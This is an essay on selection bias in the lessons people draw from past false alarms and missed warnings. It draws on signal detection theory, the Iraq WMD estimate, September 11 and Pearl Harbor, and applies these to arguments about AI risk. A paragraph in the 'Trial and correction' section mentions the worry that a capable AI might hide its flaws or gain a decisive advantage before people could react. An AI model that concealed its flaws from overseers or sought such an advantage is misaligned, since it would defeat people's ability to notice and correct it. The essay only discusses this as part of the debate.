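# Selection bias in the lessons drawn from past false alarms and missed warnings

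## Two ways to be wrong about a threat

People who argue about an uncertain danger often cite history. Those who think the danger is exaggerated list past alarms that came to nothing, and those who think it is neglected list disasters that followed ignored warnings. Both lists can be accurate, but the people who compile them choose the cases by how they ended. How much such lists can teach about the next threat matters in any field where people must act before they know the outcome, including the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), where some people warn of catastrophe and others reply that they have heard such warnings before.

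Two failures of the US intelligence agencies, little more than a year apart, show why the lists suggest opposite lessons. On September 11, 2001, nineteen men sent by the terrorist organisation al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners. The official inquiry, the 9/11 Commission (2004), counted more than 2,600 dead at the World Trade Center, 125 at the Pentagon and 256 on the planes. Parts of the government already had some information about the plot. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorists taking flight training in Arizona, and in August agents arrested a man whose behaviour at a Minnesota flight school had looked suspicious. The Commission's chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight* recounts that these reports changed nothing because no one in the warning system was looking for them.

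In October 2002 the same agencies erred the other way. In a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative form of joint assessment, they told policymakers that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, possessed biological weapons and probably held up to 500 tons of chemical ones. After the United States invaded in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no attempt to rebuild a nuclear weapons capability after 1991, no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. In its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. Its *Case Study* of Iraq traces part of the error to high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had been buying. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but their dimensions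 and material exactly matched those of ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts dismissed this as a cover story.

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), noted that critics accused the agencies of failing to connect the dots before September 11 and of overconnecting them on Iraq. Both verdicts are crude. The 9/11 Commission, in *How to Do It?* (2004), thought the failure to connect the dots was a symptom of a deeper problem, which was that no one was in charge of a case from start to finish. Even so, an official who remembers only September 11 will take the next fragments of intelligence more seriously than one who remembers only Iraq.

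### Four possible outcomes

The standard tool for sorting such cases is signal detection theory, which grew out of radar. An operator who saw a flicker on the screen had to decide whether it was an aircraft or noise, and could mistake either one for the other. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (Gary McClelland, 2011) applied the theory to intelligence analysis. The theory starts with a table of two rows and two columns, shown here with an example in each cell.

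| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Correct warning: Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | False alarm: Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002 |
| **No warning, or none that people heeded** | Missed warning: September 11 | Correct silence: countries without such weapons that nobody accused |

A *false alarm* is a warning of a danger that did not exist, or that would not have come about even if nobody had acted. A *missed warning* is a real danger that people did not notice, believe or act on, even though warning was available beforehand. This definition is broader than McClelland's "miss", in which the analyst stays quiet, because it has to cover cases like September 11, when intelligence officials warned loudly of a coming attack through the summer of 2001. *Correct warning* and *correct silence* have their plain meanings. Correct silences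 attract no attention. McClelland remarks that nobody gives the agencies credit for the countries that had no such weapons and that the United States did not invade.

The same country can belong in different cells of the table at different times. In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that its nuclear programme was far more advanced than any intelligence service had supposed. The programme therefore belongs under missed warnings in 1990 and under false alarms in 2002.

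Better evidence and better analysis reduce both false alarms and misses. But at any given level of skill, some evidence will be ambiguous, and a forecaster can then only choose which error to risk. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with two forecasters who are equally good at telling stable dictatorships from unstable ones. One would accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss, and the other would accept many misses to avoid a single false alarm.

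Some invented numbers make the point exact. Take 100 unstable regimes and 100 stable ones. The wary forecaster warns about 93 of the unstable regimes and also about 50 of the stable ones. The sceptical forecaster warns about 50 of the unstable regimes and only 7 of the stable ones. Each makes 57 mistakes. Signal detection theory measures skill by a quantity called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

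The hit rate is the share of real dangers that draw a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that draw one. The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For the wary forecaster d′ is 1.48 − 0, and for the sceptical one it is 0 − (−1.48), so both score 1.48 and have the same skill. They differ only in their threshold, the strength of evidence at which they issue a warning. The people and institutions that receive warnings have a *threshold for acting*, which is the probability of danger above which they respond.

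The table omits the *base rate*, which is how often the feared event happens among all comparable situations. In the example it was one in two, far higher than for most threats that people argue about. Suppose that only 10 regimes in 1,000 are unstable. The sceptical forecaster, with the same skill and threshold, now gives 5 correct warnings and about 69 false ones. More than nine in ten of the warnings are false, and half of the unstable regimes still get no warning. Critics who complained of constant false alarms and critics who complained of missed dangers would both be right.

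The table is also cruder than real forecasts, because careful forecasters give probabilities. If a forecaster puts the chance of an attack at 10 percent, they expect no attack nine times in ten, so a single case without an attack does not show that the forecast was bad.

### A wrong estimate and an overreaction

Everything so far concerns what people believed about a danger, which is separate from what they did about it. A *threat estimate* is a judgement, made before anyone knows the outcome, of how likely a danger is and how much harm it would do. Whatever the outcome, an *overreaction* is a response out of proportion to what people knew at the time, and an *underreaction* is a response too weak or too late for what they knew.

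A precaution can therefore be reasonable even when the estimate behind it is false. In July 2001, amid reports that al-Qaeda was about to strike, Italy closed the airspace over Genoa and placed anti-aircraft batteries at the city's airport during the G-8 summit there. The 9/11 Commission lists these measures in *The System Was Blinking Red*, its chapter on that summer. No attack came. If nobody had ever planned one, the alarm was false, but guarding the summit for its duration was still a small burden given the reports.

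But the supposition is hard to check. If somebody did plan an attack on Genoa and the batteries deterred them, the episode was an *averted disaster*, a real danger that did no harm because people acted. From outside, an averted disaster looks the same as a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, give the example of Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000 because many of them stored only the last two digits of the year. Programmers spent years on repairs and little went wrong, but people still argue over whether the repairs were the reason.

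People can also judge a danger correctly and then do too much about it, or do too much of the wrong thing. After September 11, it was clear that al-Qaeda was dangerous. The 9/11 Commission found that officials, anxious not to repeat the earlier mistakes, began circulating practically every reported threat, however dubious, as far up as the President. White House staff spent their days sifting the reports and had less time for larger policy questions. The internment of Japanese Americans after Pearl Harbor is a far graver example of how the shock of a missed warning can lead to overreaction.

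The political scientist Moshe Maor (2012) allows for this possibility in *Policy overreaction*, whose framework covers overreactions that start from accurate information as well as those that start from an overestimate. In a later post on an LSE blog, he adds that governments sometimes choose a disproportionate response deliberately, and he describes the disproportion as a poor fit between the *expected* costs and benefits of a policy. Because these are expected costs and benefits, the judgement depends on what decision-makers could foresee, and a lucky or unlucky result does not settle it.

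Even the estimate on its own raises two questions, whether it was correct and whether it was reasonable. The WMD Commission answered them differently for Iraq. It did not blame analysts for suspecting that Saddam Hussein, who had used chemical weapons and had deceived inspectors before, still had something to hide. It blamed them for treating a fair hypothesis as a presumption, for accepting bad evidence that supported it, and for not telling policymakers how weak the evidence was. The Commission thought that if analysts had openly based their case on Iraq's past conduct, they would still have been wrong but would have been much easier to defend. It had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so its verdict of "dead wrong" applies to the estimate and not to the decision to invade. People can agree about every fact in the Commission's findings and still disagree about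 whether war was a proportionate response to the estimate.

In practice, people confuse these questions. A passage from the book *Superforecasting*, which the blog Bet On It reprinted as *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch*, describes how people replace a hard question, "was the judgement reasonable?", with an easy one, "was it correct?", and believe they have answered the hard one. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was after learning what happened, makes this mistake easier to make. It makes officials who sounded a false alarm look hysterical and those who missed a real danger look blind.

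### The argument in four steps

With these distinctions in place, the case against learning from past alarms has a fairly exact form.

1. The lessons people draw from past threats come mainly from overreactions.
2. A sample of that kind cannot show how often warnings prove right, or how often people miss real dangers.
3. People and institutions that learn from such a sample raise their threshold for acting.
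4. For AI, a higher threshold would be a costly mistake.

The first step is a claim about what people read, cite and remember, and one could check it by counting. It is also easy to get wrong, because a list of "overreactions" is often just a list of false alarms. Some of those false alarms may have prompted sensible precautions, and other entries may be averted disasters.

*Learning and Evaluation* (2011), a National Research Council study of how to improve intelligence analysis, illustrates selection bias with investors who admire an adviser for predicting a market crash without asking how many other crashes the adviser predicted that never came. Someone who collects only failed predictions makes the reverse mistake by leaving out the ones that came true.

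The third step needs evidence about behaviour, because the argument requires that reading about many false alarms makes people harder to alarm in general. It might instead make them better at telling good warnings from bad ones. In signal detection theory, that improvement is a rise in d′, which need not involve any change of threshold.

The last step depends on judgements of both fact and value about how likely serious harm from AI is, how bad it would be, and how much would be lost to precautions if the danger turned out to be unreal. People who favour a low threshold usually think that missing the danger would be much worse than guarding against it needlessly. When analysts use this reasoning to excuse an inflated threat, Tetlock and Mellers call it the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence. The defence can be sound, but anyone who had overestimated the threat from Iraq could also have used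 it.

Someone could accept the first two steps and reject the others, or think a higher threshold unwise for AI regardless of what people have read about the past. The argument also applies in reverse to a reader who knows only missed warnings, such as Pearl Harbor, September 11 and COVID-19. Those cases cannot show how often warnings prove right either, because they leave out every time somebody gave a similar warning and nothing happened. A person who learned from them alone might set the threshold too low and take many needless precautions, some of them harmful.

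The Iraq error is partly a case of this. According to the WMD Commission, analysts discovered in 1991 how badly they had underestimated Iraq and were determined not to repeat the mistake, and September 11 strengthened their resolve. McClelland suspects a similar sequence in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the crew of the USS *Stark* tracked an Iraqi jet but did not judge it hostile, and it fired two missiles into the ship, killing 37 sailors. Fourteen months later, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* took an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. McClelland thinks it likely that the first disaster had made commanders in the Gulf readier to fire, though two incidents cannot prove it.

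## What a list of overreactions can and cannot prove

*Selecting on the outcome* means choosing cases because of how they ended and then drawing general lessons from them. Political scientists have long argued about this practice because many of them study rare, dramatic events such as revolutions, and the obvious way to do that is to look closely at a few famous ones. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Barbara Geddes (1990) explains that researchers who study only the countries where an event happened can learn what those countries have in common, but not whether the countries where it never happened share it too.

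Geddes's main example concerns economic growth. Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries had grown fast usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions during their fastest growth, and several scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes tested the idea on a much wider set of developing countries, leaving out special cases such as Communist states and rich oil exporters. She scored each country from 1, where unions were free and strikes legal, to 4, where the government banned or fully controlled unions, or workers faced severe violence. She compared the scores with growth in national income per person from 1960 to 1982. Slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones. The scores accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in growth, and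 more repression went with slightly slower growth.

Cases chosen for their outcome also cannot show how often that outcome occurs. The sociologist Theda Skocpol studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that foreign military threats set off revolutionary crises. Geddes looked at Latin American countries that met the other conditions in Skocpol's theory, such as self-governing villages and a dominant class with its own wealth and power. She found eight cases in which one of these countries lost a war and was also invaded or lost territory. Revolution followed within twenty years only once, in Bolivia. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without any such defeat. Geddes did not pick these countries at random and does not claim to have refuted Skocpol, but she found seven defeats that were not followed by revolution within twenty years, which a study of only successful revolutions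 would have missed.

A historian might study forty false alarms and find that in almost every one, newspapers exaggerated and somebody made money from the fear. This wouldn't show that exaggeration and profiteering are marks of a false alarm, because both may have been just as common when the danger was real.

Researchers can also select cases by outcome without meaning to. Within East Asia, Geddes's repression scores appeared to account for 56 percent of the variation in growth. A specialist on the region does not choose its countries for their growth rates, but choosing East Asia came close to selecting for fast growth, because its economies grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, against 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa.

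The choice of an end date can also distort the lesson. The economist Albert Hirschman ended a study of inflation in Chile in 1961, after two unusually calm years, and suggested that rival groups were learning that driving prices up was futile. The figures up to 1972 show no sign of this. Anyone who lists false alarms also has to choose an end date, and a warning about a slow danger will look false if the list ends before the danger arrives.

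In *Insights and Pitfalls*, Collier and Mahoney (1996) use an invented set of cases to show how large the distortion can be. Each extra unit of a cause goes with 0.77 extra units of the outcome across all the cases, but with only 0.18 among those with a high outcome. A case with little of the cause gets into the high-outcome group only if something else raised its outcome, so the group is full of exceptions. Statistical studies of such groups therefore tend to understate the effect of the main cause. Researchers who do close case studies may instead discover the "something else" and assume that it matters just as much in ordinary cases. A person who read only about false alarms might learn a great deal about hysteria and ambition but underrate how much the quality of the evidence matters, because the evidence was poor in nearly every case they saw.

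### Two histories with the same list

Suppose officials examine 200 possible threats, of which 20 are real. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms raised | 60 | 46 |
| True alarms | 16 | 2 |
| False alarms | 44 | 44 |
| Real dangers missed | 4 | 18 |
| Correct silences | 136 | 136 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 27% | 4% |
| Chance of danger when nobody raises an alarm | 3% | 12% |

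A newspaper search for false alarms would find the same 44 stories in either history. Yet people in the two histories should respond to the next alarm in opposite ways. Before any alarm, one threat in ten is real. In history A, an alarm raises the chance of danger from 10 percent to 27 percent. In history B, it lowers the chance to 4 percent, so people should worry more about the threats that nobody is warning about. In signal detection theory, d′ is about 1.5 in history A and about −0.6 in history B, which is worse than guessing.

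A longer list would not help unless the collector also counted the alarms that came true. The list also does not show how readily these officials panic. They raised false alarms about 44 of 180 harmless threats, or roughly one in four. If they had examined 2,000 harmless threats, the same 44 false alarms would be about one in 45. A list of disasters has the same weakness, since a book about four missed dangers could come from either history. A full count is hard to make for real alarms, and it would still leave out the harm each kind of error does.

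### The argument from overestimation

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic. The same month Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, took part in the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto, and argued against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. He reminded the audience that the Catholic church had opposed the printing press for fear of losing control of its dogma, and that people had once thought nobody could breathe on a train going at 50 km/h. Critics call this reasoning the *argument from overestimation* and set it out as follows:

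1. People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. Therefore, people probably overestimate the risks of AI.

The claim that people *usually* overestimate such risks is about frequency, so it needs a count. Andreessen instead points to Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old press clippings about the fear of new things. Its stated purpose is to educate people about technophobia and moral panics, and its makers believe that looking back at old fears is the best cure for new ones. Collecting mistakes is fine for that purpose, but the collection can't show how often such fears are wrong. Feifer (2018), who made a podcast of the same name, wrote in the *Washington Post* that current fears about screens might prove justified but that technological fear-mongering had a weak track record. The evidence was years of reading old warnings about dozens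 of innovations "now taken for granted". People mostly take for granted the innovations that turned out well, so looking at warnings about those innovations largely determined the result.

Alan Jacobs, in his annotations to Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people were in Pessimists Archive. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in an endorsement that the archive reprints in its newsletter, wondered whether warnings of human extinction from AI would one day appear in the archive too. If the archive includes only failed warnings, visitors will find only failures, no matter how often other warnings come true.

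The list of overreactions is open to a survivorship objection. Fire, writing, printing, trains and computers are on it because people still use them and no longer much fear them. Passenger airships and some food additives and pesticides proved dangerous, so the people who warned about them are left out. The list therefore shows only that people overestimate the risks of technologies that turn out to be safe, which is nearly true by definition. Applying it to AI requires assuming that AI will turn out to be safe, which is the point in dispute. The objection doesn't show that AI is dangerous, and it would be the same mistake to conclude from a list of airships and pesticides that AI will probably do harm.

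Collections can also lean the other way. *Techno-Optimism Archive* (Łukasik, 2026) describes a curated set of press items in which people promised that new technologies would solve major social, political, moral and economic problems. Even if every clipping in both archives is genuine, a reader can't tell from them how often the fears or the promises proved right.

AI is a new technology, but that description puts it in a very broad group. Collier and Mahoney warn that a wide comparison helps only if the same causes are at work throughout it, and it is hard to see what causes bicycles, pesticides and AI have in common. One reader defended the broad group in a comment on *The technology bucket error*, an online essay on this question. The reader argued that nobody has yet built a general AI to test, so nobody has the evidence to put it in a narrower group. The reader compared the choice to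 a bone marrow replacement that kills up to 66 percent of patients, when refusing it means certain death. Patients cannot know whether they will survive, so they have to go by the overall rate. This reasoning is sound for the patient only because doctors count the patients who die as well as those who live. A list of technologies that turned out well leaves out those that turned out badly, so it cannot provide such a rate.

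Even a sound version of the argument that people overestimate risks would not show that those risks are small. If the public put the chance of a disaster at 40 percent and the right figure was 10 percent, the public would have overestimated the danger, but it would still be serious.

Neither man rested his whole case on history. Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about. His main reason for dismissing extinction is that AI is code, with no goals of its own. Accounts of LeCun's debate differ. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023), who openly sided with those who fear AI, judged that LeCun and his partner Melanie Mitchell had offered little more than the rule that past fears came to nothing. A commenter on the post thought LeCun had used past panics only to prepare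 the audience for his later arguments, and pointed out that an opponent, Max Tegmark, had done the same by describing how weapons progressed from sticks to bombs. On this reading, both histories are weak evidence, and it is fair to use either as long as nobody treats it as stronger.

Most of this discussion has taken place on blogs and in public debates. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that academics have given the sceptics' arguments little rigorous attention. Their paper reconstructs the three arguments they consider most popular, which do not include the argument from overestimation.

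### Trial and correction

Some sceptics answer the survivorship objection by changing their argument to say that technologies become safe because people make them safe. Engines caught fire in all kinds of vehicles until engineers added firewalls and fire suppression systems. There are many more wrong ways than right ways to build almost any machine, and people found the right ones by trial and error.

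LeCun relied on this idea more than on old panics. Before the debate, he told the Canadian outlet The Hub that making AI safe was an engineering problem like making turbojets safe, which nobody could have done in 1930, before turbojets existed. He said engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them where they could switch them off, and improve them step by step. If engineers could not make such systems safe, people would not build them. His precedents were nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for nuclear-powered rockets, both of which he said people had given up as too dangerous.

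This is a better argument, because it describes how a danger shrinks and does not depend on how often people panic. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that people usually overestimate the risks. If early engines did catch fire, the people who feared fire were right about those engines, and their fear may have helped make later ones safer. Nuclear cars would be an averted disaster, so a list of everyday technologies that once frightened people would omit them.

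Old newspapers cannot show whether correction will work for AI. Correction requires failures that people notice, understand and survive. An engine fire meets those conditions, and even a fire that destroys a city leaves people elsewhere who can learn from it. People who expect catastrophe think that a very capable AI might hide its flaws, or gain a decisive advantage before anyone could react. Sceptics reply that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, that computing power is limited, and that people would have other AI systems to help them stop a dangerous one. LeCun said he had thought of a way to make AI controllable, but that nobody had built it yet and so nobody knew whether it worked.

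### Coffee and chain reactions

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised a cruder version of the argument. As he put it, people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and therefore AI will be safe too. algon33 (2025), in *The doomers were right*, reports that he was attacking LeCun's comparison of AI fears to old fears of coffee, which another writer, Daniel Jeffries, defended. Alexander looked for a charitable reading but found none that worked. If the idea was that most technologies turn out well, he could not see why the same people also cited overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. If it was that prophecies of doom always fail, the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS were all mass deaths of the kind such prophecies describe.

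The fear of coffee may not have been a false alarm. As Alexander notes, rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people who met in them did help bring about the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. LeCun's example of the printing press has the same weakness, since the Catholic Church did lose control of doctrine in much of Europe during the Reformation, which printing helped spread.

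Alexander then admitted that his own side argues the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could release it. Alexander had thought this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible, but on reflection he could not say why it was better than the coffee argument. Rutherford's mistake refutes anyone who claims to be completely certain, but few people do. Experts have also been right to call some things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

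Such examples may work as reminders that people often worry about nothing. Coffee, for instance, might bring to mind the panics over marijuana and violent video games. But a reader could just as easily think of tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, which people worried about too little. Alexander argued that the examples would count as evidence only if someone showed that panics are more common than ignored dangers. He suspected that nobody had done this and that it might be impossible, but he also thought that insisting on it would rule out most ordinary argument.

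The two invented histories suggest that his test should be stricter. False alarms outnumber missed dangers by 44 to 4 in history A and by 44 to 18 in history B, yet an alarm is far more likely to be right in history A. To judge a new alarm, people need to know how many past alarms were true, including those that others heeded in time. Heeded alarms are easy to forget because there is less to tell about a danger that people dealt with.

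Alexander also saw that the value of an example depends on how someone found it. He imagined a person arguing that Russia would win its war with Ukraine because it had good tanks. The tanks would be weak evidence if the person had picked one aspect of the war at random, but almost no evidence if they had searched for points in Russia's favour, since any army is better than its enemy at something.

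In the invented histories, an alarm drawn at random is false 73 percent of the time in history A and 96 percent of the time in history B. If one alarm drawn at random from an unknown history is false, that favours history B by 1.3 to 1. Ten random draws that are all false favour it by about 18 to 1. But a collector who sets out to find ten false alarms will find them in either history, so those ten do not favour either one.

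### When a one-sided list is enough

Some methodologists advise researchers to avoid studies in which every case ended the same way. Collier and Mahoney think this goes too far, and one of their examples shows that the right choice of cases depends on the question. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, criticised research on deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening a response, because it dealt almost entirely with cases in which deterrence had failed. They wrote of one major book, by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, that "the cumulative impression is overwhelming, and the mind tends to succumb". George and Smoke replied that they wanted to know how failures differ from one another, and failures were the right cases for that question. Some attackers struck fast to present the defender with a fait accompli, while others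 probed or applied pressure gradually. Collier and Mahoney accept the reply but note that George and Smoke sometimes used the same cases to judge deterrence theory as a whole, which cannot be done with failures alone.

The simplest legitimate use of a past false alarm is to show that an error is possible, since a single case can refute the claim that it never happens. The mistake over Iraq's aluminium tubes proves that most of a country's intelligence agencies can be wrong at once, so broad agreement among specialists does not guarantee that a threat is real. It does not show that specialists are likely to be wrong next time.

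Anyone who wants to learn how false alarms arise would also naturally start by studying them. Geddes considers such studies ideal for working out in detail how something came about and for suggesting causes. The WMD Commission's inquiry into Iraq was one. False alarms can even rule out some explanations. If one arose without sensational press coverage, such coverage is not necessary to produce a false alarm. But to find out whether a feature separates false alarms from true ones, researchers must also look for it in the true ones.

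Andreessen borrows from economists a division of reformers into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in a danger, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from new rules. He finds both among the people who warn about AI. But one of his examples is the American banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and that crisis was real. The presence of both groups therefore does not show that an alarm is false, and Andreessen acknowledges that the Baptists are sometimes right.

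A list of false alarms can also show how much harm drastic measures do when the estimate behind them is wrong. Here the mistaken estimate is the cause and the harm is the outcome, so it makes sense to choose cases in which the estimate was mistaken. Collier and Mahoney explain that choosing cases by a cause does not normally bias the result the way choosing them by an outcome does. The bias comes back if the collector keeps only the most harmful cases. A list that included the invasion of Iraq and left out cheap precautions, such as the anti-aircraft batteries at Genoa, would make acting on any false alarm look ruinous.

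## Pearl Harbor, September 11 and COVID-19: warnings missed or discounted

Commonly cited cases of missed warnings include the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, September 11 and the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. A warning helps only if people collect evidence of the danger, interpret it correctly, believe it and respond effectively. The three cases failed at different steps, so a lesson that fits one may be useless for another.

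### Pearl Harbor

On the morning of December 7, 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at its base in Hawaii. Johnson's *Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor* puts the American dead at 2,403.

American officials had been expecting war with Japan, partly because they were reading its diplomats' messages. In September 1940 army codebreakers had solved PURPLE, the machine cipher Japan used for its most secret messages to and from its embassies. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, writes in a 1991 article on HistoryNet that the codebreakers solved most PURPLE messages within hours. Officers carried the most important ones in locked briefcases to the president and a handful of senior officials, then took them back and burned them. On November 5, 1941, these officials could read that Tokyo had one "absolutely final" proposal left if its current one failed.

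The American codebreakers could not learn about the attack from Japan's diplomatic messages, because Tokyo never told its ambassadors about it. The strike force kept radio silence as it crossed the Pacific. The Japanese navy's main operational code, which the Americans called JN-25b, might have revealed more, but by December the codebreakers could understand only 10 to 15 percent of each message.

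Messages to Japan's consulate in Honolulu came closer to a warning. On November 15 Tokyo asked for twice-weekly reports on the ships in harbour, and in another message it told the consulate to divide the anchorage into small areas and report the position of ships in each. Japan was also collecting reports on the Panama Canal, San Diego and Seattle. Between August 1 and December 6 the Americans intercepted 59 messages of this kind about the Philippines and only 20 about Hawaii. In hindsight the Honolulu requests look like preparation for a bombing raid, but officers at the time thought the Japanese were being thorough or wanted shorter telegrams.

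On November 27 Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, sent Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet at Pearl Harbor, a message that he was to consider a "war warning". Stark expected Japan to make an aggressive move within days and named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. He did not mention Hawaii. The same day the army told General Walter Short, its commander there, that hostile action was possible at any moment and that he should carry out reconnaissance without alarming civilians. Short decided that the main danger was sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that they were easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. He reported to Washington that he had taken precautions against sabotage, and nobody there told him that this was not enough.

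Short's predecessor, General Charles Herron, had reacted very differently to an earlier warning. In June 1940 Washington ordered him to prepare for a possible raid from across the Pacific. He put his whole command on alert, issued live ammunition to the gun crews and kept them ready for weeks. No raid came. Washington sent further warnings as relations with Japan worsened in July and October 1941, and again nothing happened in Hawaii. Neither Short nor Kimmel had held his post during the 1940 alert, which was by far the most disruptive, and this weakens the case that the alerts had dulled their reactions.

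Two more warnings came on the morning of the attack. Shortly before 7 a.m. the crew of the destroyer USS *Ward* reported attacking a submarine near the harbour entrance. Kimmel waited for confirmation because, he later explained, there had been many false reports of submarines. Just after 7 a.m. two privates at a radar station in the north of Oahu picked up a very large formation of aircraft more than 130 miles away. They telephoned the information centre, where the lieutenant on duty knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry about it. The first bombs fell less than an hour later, which was too little time to save the fleet but enough to man the guns and get some fighters into the air.

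### Signals and noise

In 1962 Roberta Wohlstetter, who worked on defence at the RAND Corporation, offered the best-known explanation in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. She distinguished *signals*, the pieces of evidence that pointed to what Japan did, from *noise*, the much larger number that pointed to something else. As History News Network summarises her argument, the main difficulty was telling the two apart. The Americans had relevant information, but it was mixed up with reports of a Japanese attack on Russia, Thailand, the Philippines and the Panama Canal, many of which were just as believable at the time. Johnson recalls that readers hailed the explanation as brilliant and that one government after another consulted Wohlstetter about warning.

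The radar contact fits her account well. The Japanese aircraft were the signal, and the bombers from California, which really were on their way, were the noise. The missing carriers also fit. In the autumn of 1941, American radio analysts noticed that several Japanese aircraft carriers had dropped out of the radio traffic. The same thing had happened in February and July, and both times the analysts correctly supposed that the carriers were staying near Japan. In the autumn they reasonably relied on that experience and supposed the same thing, but this time they were wrong.

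Kahn thinks Wohlstetter was wrong. In his view, there was no true signal of the attack hidden in the noise, because no Japanese message that the Americans could have solved contained anything about attacking Pearl Harbor. The disagreement depends partly on whether the evidence was supposed to show that war was close or where it would begin. Most senior officials correctly concluded from plentiful evidence that war was close, but there was hardly any evidence that it would begin in Hawaii. In signal detection terms, d′ was high for *whether* war was coming and close to zero for *where* it would start. Officers with a lower threshold for warning would therefore have had to warn about every American base in the Pacific.

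If Kahn is right, the Americans were surprised mostly because they had collected too little intelligence. He suggests that they would have needed many more naval intercepts, a spy near the top of the Japanese government or regular flights over Japan, and that even then they might not have discovered the plan. The U.S. Naval Institute's *How Japanese Did It* (2009) likewise attributes the surprise to careful Japanese deception and security. But Kahn's argument is about codebreaking, and the submarine and the radar contact were true signals of an attack on Oahu.

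The American and British governments began releasing their wartime intercepts in 1977, and the volume led the British historian John Costello to conclude, much as Wohlstetter had, that American intelligence was overloaded. Fred Parker, a retired intelligence analyst, studied Japanese naval messages that the Americans intercepted before the attack but decrypted only afterwards. He found references to a tanker waiting on what became the strike force's route home, and an order to "Climb Mount Niitaka 1208", where 1208 meant December 8, the date in Tokyo when the attack took place. He believes that these messages, read in time, would have pointed to Pearl Harbor. Kahn replies that they do so only for someone who already knows that Pearl Harbor was the target. Johnson prefers the view of the historian Robert Ferrell, who thought that the intercepts went to so many important people that nobody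 was responsible for evaluating them. An official who hands back each message before seeing the next would find it hard to notice a pattern.

Another group of writers, the revisionists, argued that President Roosevelt knew the attack was coming and let it happen so that the United States would enter the war. Johnson traces the theory to the party politics of the 1940s and 1950s and finds little evidence for it. One of its later witnesses was a naval reservist who recalled plotting mysterious radio signals from the northern Pacific in 1941. When experts questioned him, he could not say where the signals had come from or how anyone had known they were Japanese.

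### September 11

The warnings before September 11 were stronger. From January 20 to September 10, 2001, the CIA included more than 40 articles about Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, in the President's Daily Brief, a short digest of intelligence for the president and a few others. The 9/11 Commission's chapter on that summer shows that many senior officials believed the warnings. On June 28, Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, wrote that he and analysts at four agencies were convinced that a major attack was likely in July.

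Overseas, officials responded to the threat by closing the embassy in Yemen, moving ships out of port in Bahrain and working with foreign governments to disrupt al-Qaeda cells in some 20 countries. But Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, wondered whether bin Laden was only studying how the United States would react. July 4, the date that worried officials most, passed without an attack, but Clarke's group decided to stay on alert. At the end of July the stream of reports stopped. Clarke urged his superiors to keep up their guard, citing a report that al-Qaeda had only postponed its attack.

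Very little of this activity reached the agencies responsible for domestic security. On July 5 Clarke and the CIA briefed officials from several of them, including the immigration, customs and aviation agencies. The officials understood that they could not send warnings to their field offices. The immigration official asked for a summary she could share but never received one. The Federal Aviation Administration could order airlines to tighten security, but none of the orders it issued that summer strengthened checks at airports or protection on board. It gave airlines a CD-ROM that mentioned suicide hijackings, but assured them that no group seemed to be considering any.

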